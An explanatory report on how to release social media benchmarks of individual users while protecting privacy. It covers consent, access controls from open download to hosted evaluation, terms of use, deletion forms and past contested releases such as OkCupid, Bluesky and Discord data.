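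A claimed privacy guarantee can be much weaker than it sounds. Some teams protect single posts instead of whole users. With 30 posts per user, ε = 1 for each post can add up to ε = 30 for the person, which is no meaningful protection. Others add noise to only one step. Ma and colleagues tried a noisy version of their method and state that the guarantee covers only one selection step, not the text they would release.

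### Why the conflict has no technical fix

The same signals that identify people to an attacker also make up the test. A model can only recognise a user by habits and interests that set that user apart, and an attacker can use them too. How much an alteration costs therefore depends on which of the three tasks the benchmark contains:

| Alteration | Authorship verification | Post generation | Attribute inference |
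|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, coarser times | Works | Works | Works |
| New pseudonym in each thread | Impossible | Impossible | One thread at a time |
| Grouping | Tests membership of a group | Tests imitation of a group | Group averages only |
| Paraphrasing | Tests topics, hardly style | Tests content, hardly style | Mostly works |
| Fully synthetic users | Tests an LLM's invented styles | Tests an LLM's invented styles | Works, with known answers |
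| Differential privacy for whole users, small ε | Impossible | Impossible | Overall statistics only |

Judging by the table, a benchmark could use invented users for some tasks and real users for others. Davoudi and colleagues, for example, use the same dataset of real users for all three of their tasks. They could publish the attribute inference task with invented users, and would then need real users only for the other two.

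### Recruiting people who consent

Recruiting real users who agree to take part can avoid the conflict, because the benchmark can keep their distinctive habits. Consent also answers the objection that has already ended one release. In 2024, a Hugging Face employee withdrew a dataset of a million Bluesky posts and wrote, in a post quoted by 404 Media, that the collection had "violated principles of transparency and consent".

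Ranking models takes fewer people than most benchmarks contain, although a smaller sample is usually considered the main drawback of altering the data. Of the two studies of imitation in chats, one had 12 targets and the other had one. If a model's accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 400 users give a margin of error of about 1 point, and 13,350 users give about 0.2. Few comparisons need the extra precision. A smaller sample is a greater problem for small groups, since 20 users from one minority among the 400 would give a margin of more than 4 points.

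Recruiting users takes work but is feasible. If one person in 20 agrees, recruiting 400 users requires 8,000 invitations, or about 133 hours at a minute each. The Community Archive shows that some people will share their posts without being asked individually.

Bias is the harder problem, and a larger sample won't remove it. People who agree to take part are probably more open, more likely to post under their own names and more interested in technology. Those with the most to lose will stay out, which protects them but means the scores may not apply to guarded, pseudonymous writers. The team could partly check this by running the models privately on a broader sample and seeing whether they rank in the same order. That would still involve processing posts from people who haven't agreed, so the team would need a legal basis.

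An account owner's consent doesn't cover the other people in the record. Every item in Schwager and colleagues' reply-prediction task includes someone else's post. The releaser can paraphrase these posts, since the task requires only their content and doesn't test the other person's style. The releaser should also mask or cut passages about relatives and friends.

Volunteers also need to know what they are agreeing to. A releaser can show them their own record and the results of the deanonymisation test, and let them remove posts before publication. The releaser should also tell them that later models may infer more from the data than current models can, and that a release can't be undone.

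## Choosing who gets access and how

Altering a benchmark lowers its risk but rarely removes it, so the releaser also has to decide who may have the data. Access controls don't change the posts, so an approved researcher can still find out who wrote a verbatim post by searching for its text.

### Seven levels, from open to closed

The times below are rough estimates for a benchmark with a few hundred interested users.

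| Access level | Who checks what | What it stops | How people get round it | Wait and staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nobody | Nothing | No need to | None |
| Automatic gate | Software checks for an account and a click on "agree" | Crawlers, anonymous downloads | Throwaway account, ungated copy | Seconds; no staff |
| Gate with human review | The team or a repository checks who the person is and why they want the data | Casual misuse, clumsy impostors | False purpose, leaked copy | Days to weeks; minutes per request |
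| Signed agreement with an institution | Legal and data officers check the employer and its security | People with no employer to answer for them | Careless or dishonest staff | Weeks to months; hours per request |
| Secure environment | The host checks the person and whatever they take out | Bulk copying | Photos of the screen, text hidden in results | Months to build; permanent staff |
| Hosted evaluation | The host checks submitted software and its output | Outsiders reading the posts | Software that smuggles text into its output | Weeks to build; hours per round |
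| No release | The team guards its own storage | All outside use | Theft, or a leak from the team | Storage only |

### Open downloads and automatic gates

Open download is still common for social media data, even on sensitive subjects. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) notes that many mental health datasets built from social media are openly released, while clinical ones are rarely public. A Reddit post about depression can reveal as much as a line in a medical file, and it is much easier to trace. Access to clinical data is probably tighter because of hospital rules more than because of any difference in risk.

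An automatic gate is the restriction that takes the least effort to add to an open release. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, automatic approval is the default once a dataset's owner turns on access requests. The user logs in, agrees to share a username and email address, and gets the files at once. The owner can add questions about the user's company, country or purpose, but under automatic approval nobody has to read the answers before the user gets access. Owners can switch to manual approval, but a person may still not review the requests, because owners can have a script approve them.

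*AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of hostile language about autistic people, uses a password to keep out bots, and anyone can find the password in the paper. This is worth doing for a user-level benchmark too, because it makes it harder for crawlers to add the test answers to the training data of future models, and for someone to find a user's whole record by searching for a phrase they remember.

A gate that approves requests automatically also gives the releaser a list of recipients. Hugging Face lets the owner download each requester's username, name and email address, with the time of the request. The releaser needs this list to tell recipients when a social media user has asked for their data to be deleted. Owners can block anyone at any time, but that person keeps any files they have already downloaded.

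### Gates with human review

Access requirements vary between gated datasets. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a set of psychiatric records translated from Romanian. Applicants must state their affiliation and intended use, and agree not to identify patients or pass the data on. In *Cephalonauts One*, Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) released brain scans of three people listening to podcasts, which users can load after they log in and get approval. The three listeners signed consent forms and received €80 per session, so the gate adds to the protection they already had.

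An affiliation typed into a form is easy to invent. Another Hugging Face gate requires a certificate from a research ethics course, with a link that the dataset owner can use to verify it. Checking the link takes about a minute, and the certificate is harder to fake than a typed affiliation.

PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run by a laboratory at MIT, does this on a large scale. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes the process for its sensitive datasets:

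1. The applicant submits information about themselves and their research. PhysioNet may email a reference, and students and postdocs have to name their supervisor, according to Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*.
2. The applicant completes a course on research with human data and uploads the report.
3. PhysioNet staff check both.
4. The applicant signs a data use agreement for the particular dataset.

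Each person must apply for access individually. An approved professor may not share the files with a class or even the rest of their team. Approval normally takes one to two weeks, but in April 2022 PhysioNet (2022) warned applicants to expect up to 45 days.

ORCID (2022), which runs a system of identifiers for researchers, reported that PhysioNet staff were reviewing about 350 applications a week. If each took ten minutes, that would be about 58 hours a week, or one and a half full-time jobs. At the same rate, a benchmark with 200 requests a year would need only about 33 hours a year.

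The bigger problem for a small team is that someone must handle access requests for as long as the benchmark is available. In a 2022 study, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 health papers whose researchers had promised to share it on request. They received data for only 122 (6.8%). A PhD student who builds a benchmark will probably have another job in three years, and if nobody handles the requests, new researchers can't get access. For this reason alone, a repository with paid staff is a better gatekeeper.

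PhysioNet receives 350 applications a week despite its strict access requirements. That figure doesn't include people who gave up on getting access, and some of PhysioNet's records have no open substitute. A benchmark competes with others that anyone can download immediately, so strict requirements may drive away more of its users. No published study seems to have measured this loss for user-level benchmarks.

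Data can also leak when recipients are reviewed before they get access. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. A single recipient can cause a leak, so the number of recipients matters as much as how carefully each is vetted. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and 63% with 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

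### Agreements with institutions and secure environments

A signed agreement makes a researcher's employer responsible for what its staff do with the data. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes such an arrangement for facial expression data on 49 employees of a Chinese technology company. Academics apply to an independent committee and sign a written agreement. The committee considers requests for more detailed data case by case, and the raw video never leaves the company.

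The paper's abstract puts the hourly data behind the agreement, but its table of sensitivity levels lists them as public, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them non-commercially. A releaser should state each file's access level once, on the download page, and make the paper match it.

In a secure environment, researchers work on the data inside a system that the host controls, and the host checks what they take out. Social Science One combined this with signed agreements. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded it in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data. They expected the first large dataset to take two months, but it took 20, and some funders began to pull out during the delay. The dataset, released in February 2020, covered 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with noise added for differential privacy.

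In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data academics had been using for over a year left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Nobody outside Facebook could inspect the raw records.

Secure environments suit tables of numbers better than posts, because a researcher who can read a post on the screen can type a phrase from it into a phone. They do stop anyone from copying out 13,350 user records, which is the larger danger. A model fine-tuned inside the environment may have memorised some of the posts, and a person checking its files can't see that, so the simplest rule is to let researchers export scores but not models.

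### Vetted access under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act forces the largest online platforms to share data with researchers. Article 40 has two routes:

- **Public data.** Researchers apply directly to the platform. The European Commission (2025) lists the conditions, which include independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding and adequate data security. The research must also concern "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or fundamental rights.
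- **Data that isn't public.** Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to vet them and order the platform to share the data. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base there.

The route for non-public data opened on 28 October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes its authors' application that day to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 election. The application was refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, for failing five of seven criteria. One criterion was proof that the applicants were academics. They worked full-time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The other failed criteria included data security and the reasons for requesting those particular data and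 dates.

Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. Regulators had still not approved any requests by mid-September, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

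Article 40 doesn't give a releaser a way to distribute a benchmark. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid vetted researchers from sharing non-public data beyond their own team, so they could not release a benchmark built from it. The route for public data could help a laboratory that has post IDs and needs the posts. It now extends to Reddit, which the Commission added to its list of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But a commercial laboratory would not qualify, and platforms have resisted providing data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

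Under the detailed rules for the EU's Digital Services Act, published on EUR-Lex, platforms may suggest access conditions in proportion to how sensitive the data is, but the regulator decides. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that the regulator can also end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions. A benchmark team could borrow from this design by asking someone outside the team to decide on requests, and by approving people for one year at a time.

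### Hosted evaluation

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how outsiders can test models on standard datasets without anyone hosting those datasets openly. Researchers on authorship already had a partial answer. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, uses a platform called TIRA, and a typical task works like this:

1. The organisers give participants training data, and participants build their software on it.
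2. Participants upload the software to TIRA.
3. TIRA runs it on hidden test texts, with no internet connection.
4. The organisers look over the output and release the score.

Some PAN tasks have been close to user-level benchmarks. One 2021 task, for example, was to identify Twitter users who spread hate speech, based on 200 tweets from each. Collas and colleagues describe how the 2025 Algonauts challenge on brain data used private test sets and a public leaderboard.

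This arrangement protects only the people in the test set, because participants still receive the training data. A releaser could use only volunteers' data for training and keep everyone else's data hidden.

A benchmark host also needs a way to test models that nobody can upload. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on their own servers, so the host would have to send them the hidden posts. PhysioNet, which faces the same problem, lets researchers freely use models that run on their own machines but allows an outside service only if it retains none of the data. A benchmark host could adopt that rule, but some models would then go untested.

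Participants can learn a little about hidden answers from their scores. Suppose a test has 2,000 posts, and the model must decide whether the target user wrote each one. An exact score gives at most log₂ 2,001 ≈ 11 bits of information, so recovering all 2,000 answers would take at least 183 submissions. A limit of ten submissions a year makes this impractical. Even with the answers, participants would learn nothing about the users, because they never see the posts.

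The computing costs little. Davoudi and colleagues ran GPT-4 on roughly 32,000 authorship questions for about $150, or half a cent each. Most of the cost is paying someone to keep the system running.

If even hosting the data is too risky or too much work, the team can withhold it. Wen and Li, for example, withheld their interviews but still published their methods and results.

### The safeguards question at NeurIPS

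Many releasers first have to explain their access controls when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires a checklist with each submission. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a "high risk for misuse", such as scraped datasets. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification.

"Not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risk, which is true of most papers. That answer would be hard to defend for a user-level benchmark that includes real posts. "No" is acceptable if the authors justify it, and the guidance calls only for a good-faith effort and acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult. There seems to be no published count of the answers given for social media datasets.

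Reviewers see the checklist and may weigh it, and they can refer a paper for ethics review. But they mostly check the answer against the paper, and the release often comes later. BluePrint's download page, for instance, listed a looser licence than the one promised in its paper. An author could truthfully answer "yes" at submission and later loosen the licence, and the checklist would not reveal the change.

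Automated checking has the same weakness. The NeurIPS 2024 organisers let volunteers check their checklists with an LLM-based assistant. Most found it useful, but the organisers also showed that made-up justifications could improve its verdict.

The paper by Davoudi and colleagues describes no access controls for its planned release, so the accurate answer to whether access is controlled would be "no". Having to justify that answer in writing would have made the team think about who might download the data.

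### One decision worked through

The material that Davoudi and colleagues collected covers three groups of people.

About 120,000 of the 123,829 users in the pool are not verified, and many may be pseudonymous. The tests need very little of their data. Authorship verification used 15 settings with 50 target users each and 60 posts per user, which is at most 45,000 posts, or about 0.3% of the 17.6 million in the pool. The team used the follow network to choose some of the posts by people other than the target users, but the models never saw the network. A host could therefore build the test items once, delete or lock away the rest of the data, and run submitted models on the items.

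The 383 verified accounts belong mostly to public figures, so the release adds little to what an attacker could find. X's terms are the main obstacle to an open download. The team could share post IDs and occupation labels only after a reviewer confirms that the applicant is an academic and has accepted X's terms. Post generation needs 100 posts per user, or 38,300 IDs, far below X's monthly limit of 1.5 million.

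Nineteen adults volunteered for the user study, and each got a $15 gift card. They agreed to have their tweets and the imitations published, so the team can release both openly. The team also collected demographic details, which the stated consent doesn't cover. Anyone could link those details to an account by searching for the tweets, so the team should publish the details only as totals. Having participants send in their own tweets would be safest and would probably avoid X's limits.

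| Level | Pool of 123,829 | 383 verified accounts | 19 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | No: risk to pseudonymous users, X's terms | No: X's terms | **Yes**, for tweets and imitations |
| Automatic gate | No: a click can't show that someone is an academic | No, for the same reason | Adds little |
| Human review | No: too many people at risk if one copy leaks | **Yes**, for post IDs and occupation labels | Possible for demographic details, with new consent |
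| Signed agreement | Only with X's approval, and only for a strong research need | More work than the risk justifies | Unnecessary |
| Secure environment | Possible for the follow network, if a university will run it | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Hosted evaluation | **Yes**, for authorship verification | Useful as an addition, to keep scores comparable | Unnecessary |
| No release | **Yes**, for everything the tests don't need | Loses research value for little protection | Ignores what they agreed to |

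A single access level would suit at least two of the three groups badly. Open access would expose the 120,000 unverified users, and withholding everything would disregard the participants' consent to release their data. The access decision depends on the danger to users for the unverified pool, mostly on a contract with X for the verified accounts, and on the participants' own permission for their data.

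The participants' data can't replace the hidden test. If a model's accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, testing on 19 people gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points. That is too coarse to rank similar models, but other researchers can still use the data to check that their software works before they submit it to the host.

The decision about the verified accounts is closer than it appears in the table. A careful fraudster could pass the review, and a file with 100 posts from each of 383 people would make impersonation easier. Someone who gives that risk more weight could move this group to hosted evaluation as well. But then nobody outside the team could check the occupation labels, which took three people to settle and surely contain a few mistakes.

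### Publishing code and scores without the posts

A team that withholds posts can still publish its code, prompts and aggregate scores. In this case, that would preserve much of the research value, because most of the paper's findings are about models rather than particular users. For example, Davoudi and colleagues found that accuracy depends much more on whose posts the model must distinguish from the user's than on which users are studied. Another team could test that by running the same code on posts from its own volunteers or another platform. Repeating the experiments would also be cheap. Getting the same result with different people would be better evidence for the finding than getting the same numbers from the same file.

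Unlike a code-only release, hosted evaluation lets people score next year's model on the same scale as GPT-4. Neither option lets researchers read the items to see why a model failed, so those who need to would have to use a secure environment or collect their own data.

Publishing old prompts and logs along with the code could expose the posts that the team meant to withhold. Every post generation prompt contained a user's bio and 50 of their tweets, and the team sent its GPT-4o prompts to OpenAI in batches. If the batch files are still in the project folder, uploading the folder would publish those posts.

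Breaking the scores down too finely can also expose individual users. The 383 users fall into 38 narrower occupational groups, about ten per group on average, and some groups probably contain only one person. A table of errors for a one-person group shows what the model guessed about that person. Merging groups with fewer than ten users avoids this.

Releasing code can itself be dangerous. Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs because it was a working deanonymisation tool. Davoudi and colleagues' prompts are short and already in their paper, so publishing the rest of the code would help an impersonator very little.

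### Objections to restricting access

Whoever controls access can refuse critics and competitors. A benchmark team has a motive to turn away someone who wants to look for errors in its labels, and on Hugging Face a rejected user can't apply again. Teams can reduce this risk by writing the criteria in advance, letting an outsider decide, and publishing the number of requests, refusals and days waited. These steps only partly solve the problem, because Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has written criteria and an outside decider, and nearly a year after it opened nobody had been granted access.

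**Inequality between institutions.** Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve data protection, security and legal officers from the start, but note that very few researchers have ready access to such people. A researcher at a small university may have none of them, and people without an institution are at a greater disadvantage. Requiring a university post would exclude Nazanin Donyapour, an independent researcher who helped build the Twitter benchmark.

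PhysioNet lets applicants from anywhere take the required course for free. Hosted evaluation widens access further because the host never hands over the data and so has little reason to ask where a participant works. This is a strong argument for hosting over signed agreements. But participants still need computers to build their models, so hosting doesn't give everyone an equal chance.

Closed data makes errors hard to find and findings hard to replicate. Social Science One is the clearest case, because researchers could not have discovered from the data they had that half of US users were missing. Goanta and Iamnitchi also worry that reviewers can't validate findings from data that only one team may see.

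Model comparisons may be easier to replicate on a hosted benchmark than on an open list of post IDs, because posts vanish over time, while a hosted test is the same for everyone on a given day. A host that keeps the submitted software can also rerun it whenever the test changes, as PAN's organisers have done with programs from earlier years. Hosting still makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the data, and the best the team can do is let a few outside auditors read the items under an agreement.

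An access gate may make a team feel safe enough to release data that it should have withheld or altered. Privacy checks can have the same effect. Sun reports that the workplace data passed a test of k-anonymity, which requires every record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 other people. The reported median group has 91 members, but the dataset covers only 49 people, so the members must be records rather than people. Each person's code is also part of what defines a group, so every group contains only one employee's records. The test therefore doesn't show whether anyone can be singled out.

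The releaser should ask what harm would follow if the controls on who can get a copy failed completely. If that harm would be tolerable, as it may be for verified accounts, the controls are a useful extra precaution that deters casual misuse and records who has the data. If one leaked copy could endanger people, as with an old network of activists' accounts, the releaser should choose a form of access that never gives outsiders a copy.

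## Terms of use, deletion requests and withdrawal

Once outsiders have a copy of a benchmark, the releaser can influence its use only through the terms the recipients accepted and through later deletion requests. A licence gives permission to anyone who takes the data, whereas a data use agreement is a contract with a particular recipient, so it is better suited to imposing duties such as deleting a user's posts on request.

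### What the terms should say

| Subject | What the terms should require | Why a vaguer clause fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | No attempt to link a record to a person or account, and no contact with anyone in the data, except in security tests agreed in writing | A flat ban also stops people from testing the anonymisation |
| Imitation | Text in a user's style only for scoring a model; no posting it, sending it or presenting it as the user's | A flat ban rules out the benchmark's own task |
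| Redistribution | No passing on of posts, or of new datasets that include them | "Research use only" lets recipients share with other researchers |
| Deletion | Removal of a user's records within a set number of days of a notice, with confirmation | Without a deadline, nobody is ever late |
| Accidental identification | A prompt report to the releaser and nobody else | Recipients keep quiet if a report looks like a confession |
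| Trained models | A statement of whether recipients may train on the data and share the result | Many developers assume that data licences don't cover models |

The exception for security tests would protect people like Li, who found the weakness in Anthropic's interview transcripts. The reporting clause matters because Ko and colleagues found that an AI agent can link a person across two tables during a routine analysis. PhysioNet, the medical data repository, requires recipients to report any detail they think might identify a patient.

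An agreement should also expire, for instance after a year, and require recipients to delete their copy when it does. Those who renew can then download the current version. Without an expiry date, removing a user's posts from existing copies depends on recipients acting on deletion notices. If 90% of 200 recipients act on a notice, 20 copies still contain the posts.

Deletion requests are harder to honor for trained models than for copies of the data, because a recipient can't simply delete one user from a model. Retraining without that user's posts is realistic for small research models like the ones tuned on BluePrint, but not for a large model that a company trained partly on the posts. The simplest rule is to let recipients train small research models but not share them, and to forbid any use of the data in training general-purpose models.

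*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) shows what can happen when a dataset's terms don't say whether they cover models trained on it. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a set of celebrity faces, for non-commercial research only. Of 21 code repositories offering models trained on it, 3 repeated the restriction and 18 used licences that allow commercial use. On discussion forums, developers told one another that nearly everybody assumes data licences don't apply to models. Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and recommend that dataset creators write explicit limits on trained models.

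They also point out that a "non-commercial" restriction can fail to exclude harmful uses. The licence of another dataset, DukeMTMC, banned commercial use, but that didn't rule out government surveillance. The same restriction on a user-level benchmark wouldn't rule out use by a stalker.

### Three real sets of terms

| | BluePrint | TwinVoice | OpenMHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bluesky posts and actions | Microblog posts, Telegram messages, novels | Phone and smartwatch recordings, health questionnaires |
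| Restriction | Research only, nothing "unlawful or unethical" | No profiling or harmful decisions about individuals | Qualified researchers only, under a data use agreement |
| How the recipient accepts | Login and click, but with the MIT licence on the page in November 2025 | No step described | Click before download |
| What the people in the data chose | Nothing | Nothing | Sharing with Stanford only, or with researchers worldwide |

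Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues describe BluePrint's planned licence in one sentence, which covers research use and unlawful or unethical applications but leaves out re-identification, redistribution and trained models. "Unethical" is also too vague to prevent much misuse, because a political consultant who tunes a bot on data from a cluster of voters could call it research and see nothing wrong with it.

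Du and colleagues' ban on profiling is more specific, but it doesn't mention impersonation. That is the more obvious danger, because TwinVoice measures how well a model can stand in for a particular person.

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Stanford heart study whose participants enrolled through an app and chose to share their data either with Stanford only ("narrow" sharing) or with qualified researchers anywhere ("broad" sharing). The team may share the records of 11,894 of the 16,993 participants. It will keep the narrow group's data as a private test set for future competitions, so those participants can contribute to research without outsiders holding their records. A team that recruits volunteers for a social media benchmark could offer the same choice.

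The 30% whose records the team can't share had volunteered for a health study, so the proportion of social media users who would refuse open release may well be higher. But OpenMHC's rules are stricter on consent than on checking recipients. Schuetz and colleagues classify access to it as registration or a light-touch request, and users still accept the agreement by clicking.

### Why open licences don't protect the people in the data

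Open licences such as MIT and Creative Commons define what others may do with the licensor's copyrighted work, and are meant to make copying easy. The current Creative Commons licences explicitly exclude privacy and publicity rights.

A photographer can license a photograph but can't consent for the person in it. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* reports that the MS-Celeb-1M database held 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, collected under Creative Commons terms without asking the people pictured. Similarly, a user who licenses a post can't consent for a sister described in it.

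The team releasing a benchmark usually doesn't own the social media posts in it. Users keep the copyright in their posts, if the posts are original enough to have any. A team that puts the MIT licence on a file of these posts can license its own labels and code, but not the users' copyright.

An open licence is hard to withdraw. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, and the MIT licence has no termination clause. If Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues replace the MIT licence on BluePrint with the restrictions in their paper, anyone who downloaded the earlier version could argue that the old terms still apply to their copy.

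### Who can enforce the terms

The releaser can sue a recipient who breaks a data use agreement, but has little to claim because the harm falls on the users in the data, who didn't sign the agreement. The agreement can narrow this gap by stating that those users may enforce it. English law has allowed such clauses since 1999, and US courts recognise a similar right for people whom a contract is clearly meant to benefit. Users can also rely on data protection or privacy law, which doesn't depend on the agreement.

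US courts generally enforce terms of use if the user had to click "I agree", and often refuse if the terms were merely available somewhere on the site. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. By that standard, the profiling ban in TwinVoice's paper probably binds hardly anyone as a contract.

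Click-through terms don't bind people who get the file from the original recipient, because those people never accepted them. The releaser may not know that they exist. If the original recipient used a throwaway account, the releaser has a contract with someone it can't find.

A releaser can at least make leaks traceable by inventing ten accounts and including a different selection of them in each recipient's copy. The selection in a leaked file then identifies whose copy it was. Ten accounts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, enough for a few hundred recipients. In a benchmark of 13,350 users, they would change an accuracy score by less than 0.1 percentage points. However, two recipients could discover the method by comparing their files, and it identifies only the first leaker.

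A licence does almost nothing directly against an anonymous downloader, but third parties will act more readily if its terms clearly forbid what happened. These third parties might be a website that hosts a leaked copy, a journal that receives a paper based on it, or a university whose employee downloaded it.

### A removal form that doesn't expose the requester

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues run a public form through which Bluesky users can ask to leave BluePrint. It has to find a person's posts in a file that contains no usernames, and the design of the pseudonyms makes this possible:

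1. The user enters their account's DID, a permanent identifier that every Bluesky account has. It doesn't state a real name.
2. The team verifies the request.
3. For each thread, a program can use the team's secret key to recompute the user's pseudonym and check whether it appears there. With 6.8 million threads, this is a short job for a laptop.
4. The team deletes the matches from its own copy and from Hugging Face.

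The team does not need a table linking names to records. But anyone who stole the secret key could use it to find the threads of any Bluesky user in the data, so the team must guard the key for as long as it wants to honour requests.

The form also can't find posts that mention the requester, because the team masked all usernames in the published file. Finding those posts would require the original data.

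Four details decide whether such a form protects the people who use it:

- **Proof of ownership.** The team should check that the requester controls the account, for example through a login on the platform. Asking for a passport would create the very link that a pseudonymous user wants to avoid.
- **The reply.** It should be the same whether or not the team found anything. Otherwise a stalker could use the form to learn whether an account is in the benchmark.
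- **Timing.** Anyone who has two versions of a file can see what disappeared between them. If the team removes one person at a time, all the missing threads involve that person, which undoes the changing pseudonyms. Removing requests in batches helps, and so does dropping some users at random. If ten people ask and the team also drops 90 others, only one in ten of the users removed had asked to leave.
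- **Notice.** People can't use a form for a dataset they have never heard of. If BluePrint's 236,331 users objected at the same rate as the people whom Bisnode notified in Poland, telling them all would produce about 31,500 requests.

### Versions, contacts and triggers

Each deletion creates a new version of the dataset, and the old version must then be made unavailable. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of datasets, so posts deleted from the current file remain in the history until the owner clears that too. Research repositories such as Zenodo give each version a permanent identifier, which helps people cite the data but makes it harder to withdraw.

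Deletions also change the benchmark. If the team privately records which items each model got right, it can recompute old scores for the users who remain without keeping the deleted posts. Papers that use the benchmark should state which version of it they used.

The team releasing the benchmark needs a contact address that belongs to a laboratory or repository rather than one person, and a log of who received which version and when. The log is also personal data, so the team should store it apart from the benchmark and delete each entry once the agreement has ended and the recipient has confirmed deleting their copy.

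It is best to decide before release what would lead to withdrawal, when nobody is yet defending a published decision:

- Somebody shows that a pseudonymous user in the data can be identified. The team should stop downloads that day and then decide whether altering the data would be enough.
- The deanonymisation test identifies more people than the limit the team set. An annual rerun may be too slow, since models are quickly getting better at naming Reddit users.
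- A copy leaks from a restricted release.
- A platform, regulator or court objects.
- Nobody is left to answer deletion requests.

A withdrawal notice should say that the data is withdrawn and why, and ask recipients to delete their copies. The licence text should stay online. The notice shouldn't name anyone who was identified or explain how they were identified.

### Three releases that drew objections

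In 2016, the student Emil Kirkegaard published OkCupid profiles that he and a colleague had scraped. According to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*, the files included religion and personality traits, and the two had not asked the users or the company for permission. Kirkegaard responded that the data was already public. He told Fortune (2016) that it had seemed an obvious case of public scraping that would cause no legal problem.

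The host, the Open Science Framework, first put the files behind a password. According to Digital Trends, OkCupid said the release broke its terms and a US law against computer misuse. But Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) reports that the files came down through a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes hosts remove material when a rights holder complains. The users had no part in that claim, and it bound only the host, so anyone who had already downloaded the profiles could keep them.

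Daniel van Strien, a Hugging Face employee, uploaded a dataset of one million Bluesky posts on 26 November 2024 and apologised the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The dataset's description, quoted in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, set informal terms of use by listing impersonation and extracting personal information as "out of scope". This told well-meaning readers what the data was for, but it did not calm the people whose posts were in it.

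Many of the objections weren't legal. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, a thread on the dataset's page, tobiasdrundridge objected to being treated as a resource. Others replied that Bluesky is open by design, that anyone could collect the same posts within hours, and that archives of published material are valuable. Van Strien agreed there that it would have been better to let people decide.

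Withdrawing the dataset didn't reduce the number of posts in circulation. 404 Media found that other people had uploaded sets of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts, some of them to taunt the users who had complained. The largest set was about 300 times the size of the withdrawn one. The publicity probably caused these uploads more than the withdrawal did, since they began as a reaction to the outcry.

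The later uploaders were also harder to hold to any rule. Bluesky's developer guidelines require services to offer a way to delete users' content. When lgrobol complained in *Legal issue(s)* that one copy had no opt-out, the reply was that Bluesky's terms gave permission and that the guidelines didn't apply to a dataset. Neil Brown, a lawyer whom 404 Media consulted, rejected the idea that the GDPR lets people use public posts freely. Brown added that processing Europeans' data doesn't by itself make someone subject to the GDPR, so it may not apply to a hobbyist outside Europe.

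404 Media contrasts the upload with a far larger research dataset from earlier in 2024, which contained 235 million Bluesky posts. That dataset had anonymised users and clear instructions for opting out, the two things van Strien's critics were asking for.

In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) collected 2.05 billion messages by 4.7 million users from 3,167 public Discord servers (the platform's name for its group chats). 404 Media, in *Researchers scrape 2 billion Discord messages and publish them online*, doubted that anybody would be comfortable having almost a decade of their messages in a public file. Excluding bots, the dataset has about 356 messages per user, several times more than most user-level benchmarks.

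Aquino and colleagues had already answered this objection. They argue that the servers are public under terms every user accepts, that they followed the rules of Discord's official interface, and that they anonymised the data, though they accept that no method is perfect. But they anonymised users by hashing each ID and keeping the first 12 characters, and they don't mention a secret key. If they didn't use one, anybody who knows a user's Discord ID, which other members can look up, could compute the hash and find all of that person's messages. Shortening the hash hardly helps, because 12 hexadecimal characters are still enough to give nearly every user a different one.

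The same weakness would let users find their own messages, but the paper describes no way to ask for their removal. The files were openly available on the research repository Zenodo, so copies can remain even if the originals are deleted. 404 Media also mentions Searchcord, a separate tool that shows Discord chats with names attached. If a message appears in both, searching for it in Searchcord would reveal its author.

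Platforms can act quickly against someone who is still collecting data. 404 Media's *Discord shuts down Spy Pet bots that scraped, sold user messages* describes how Discord banned the accounts behind a service that sold users' messages. The service's coverage fell from about 14,000 servers to zero, and its website went offline. A platform can't stop people from using a finished file this way, because they don't need accounts to use it.

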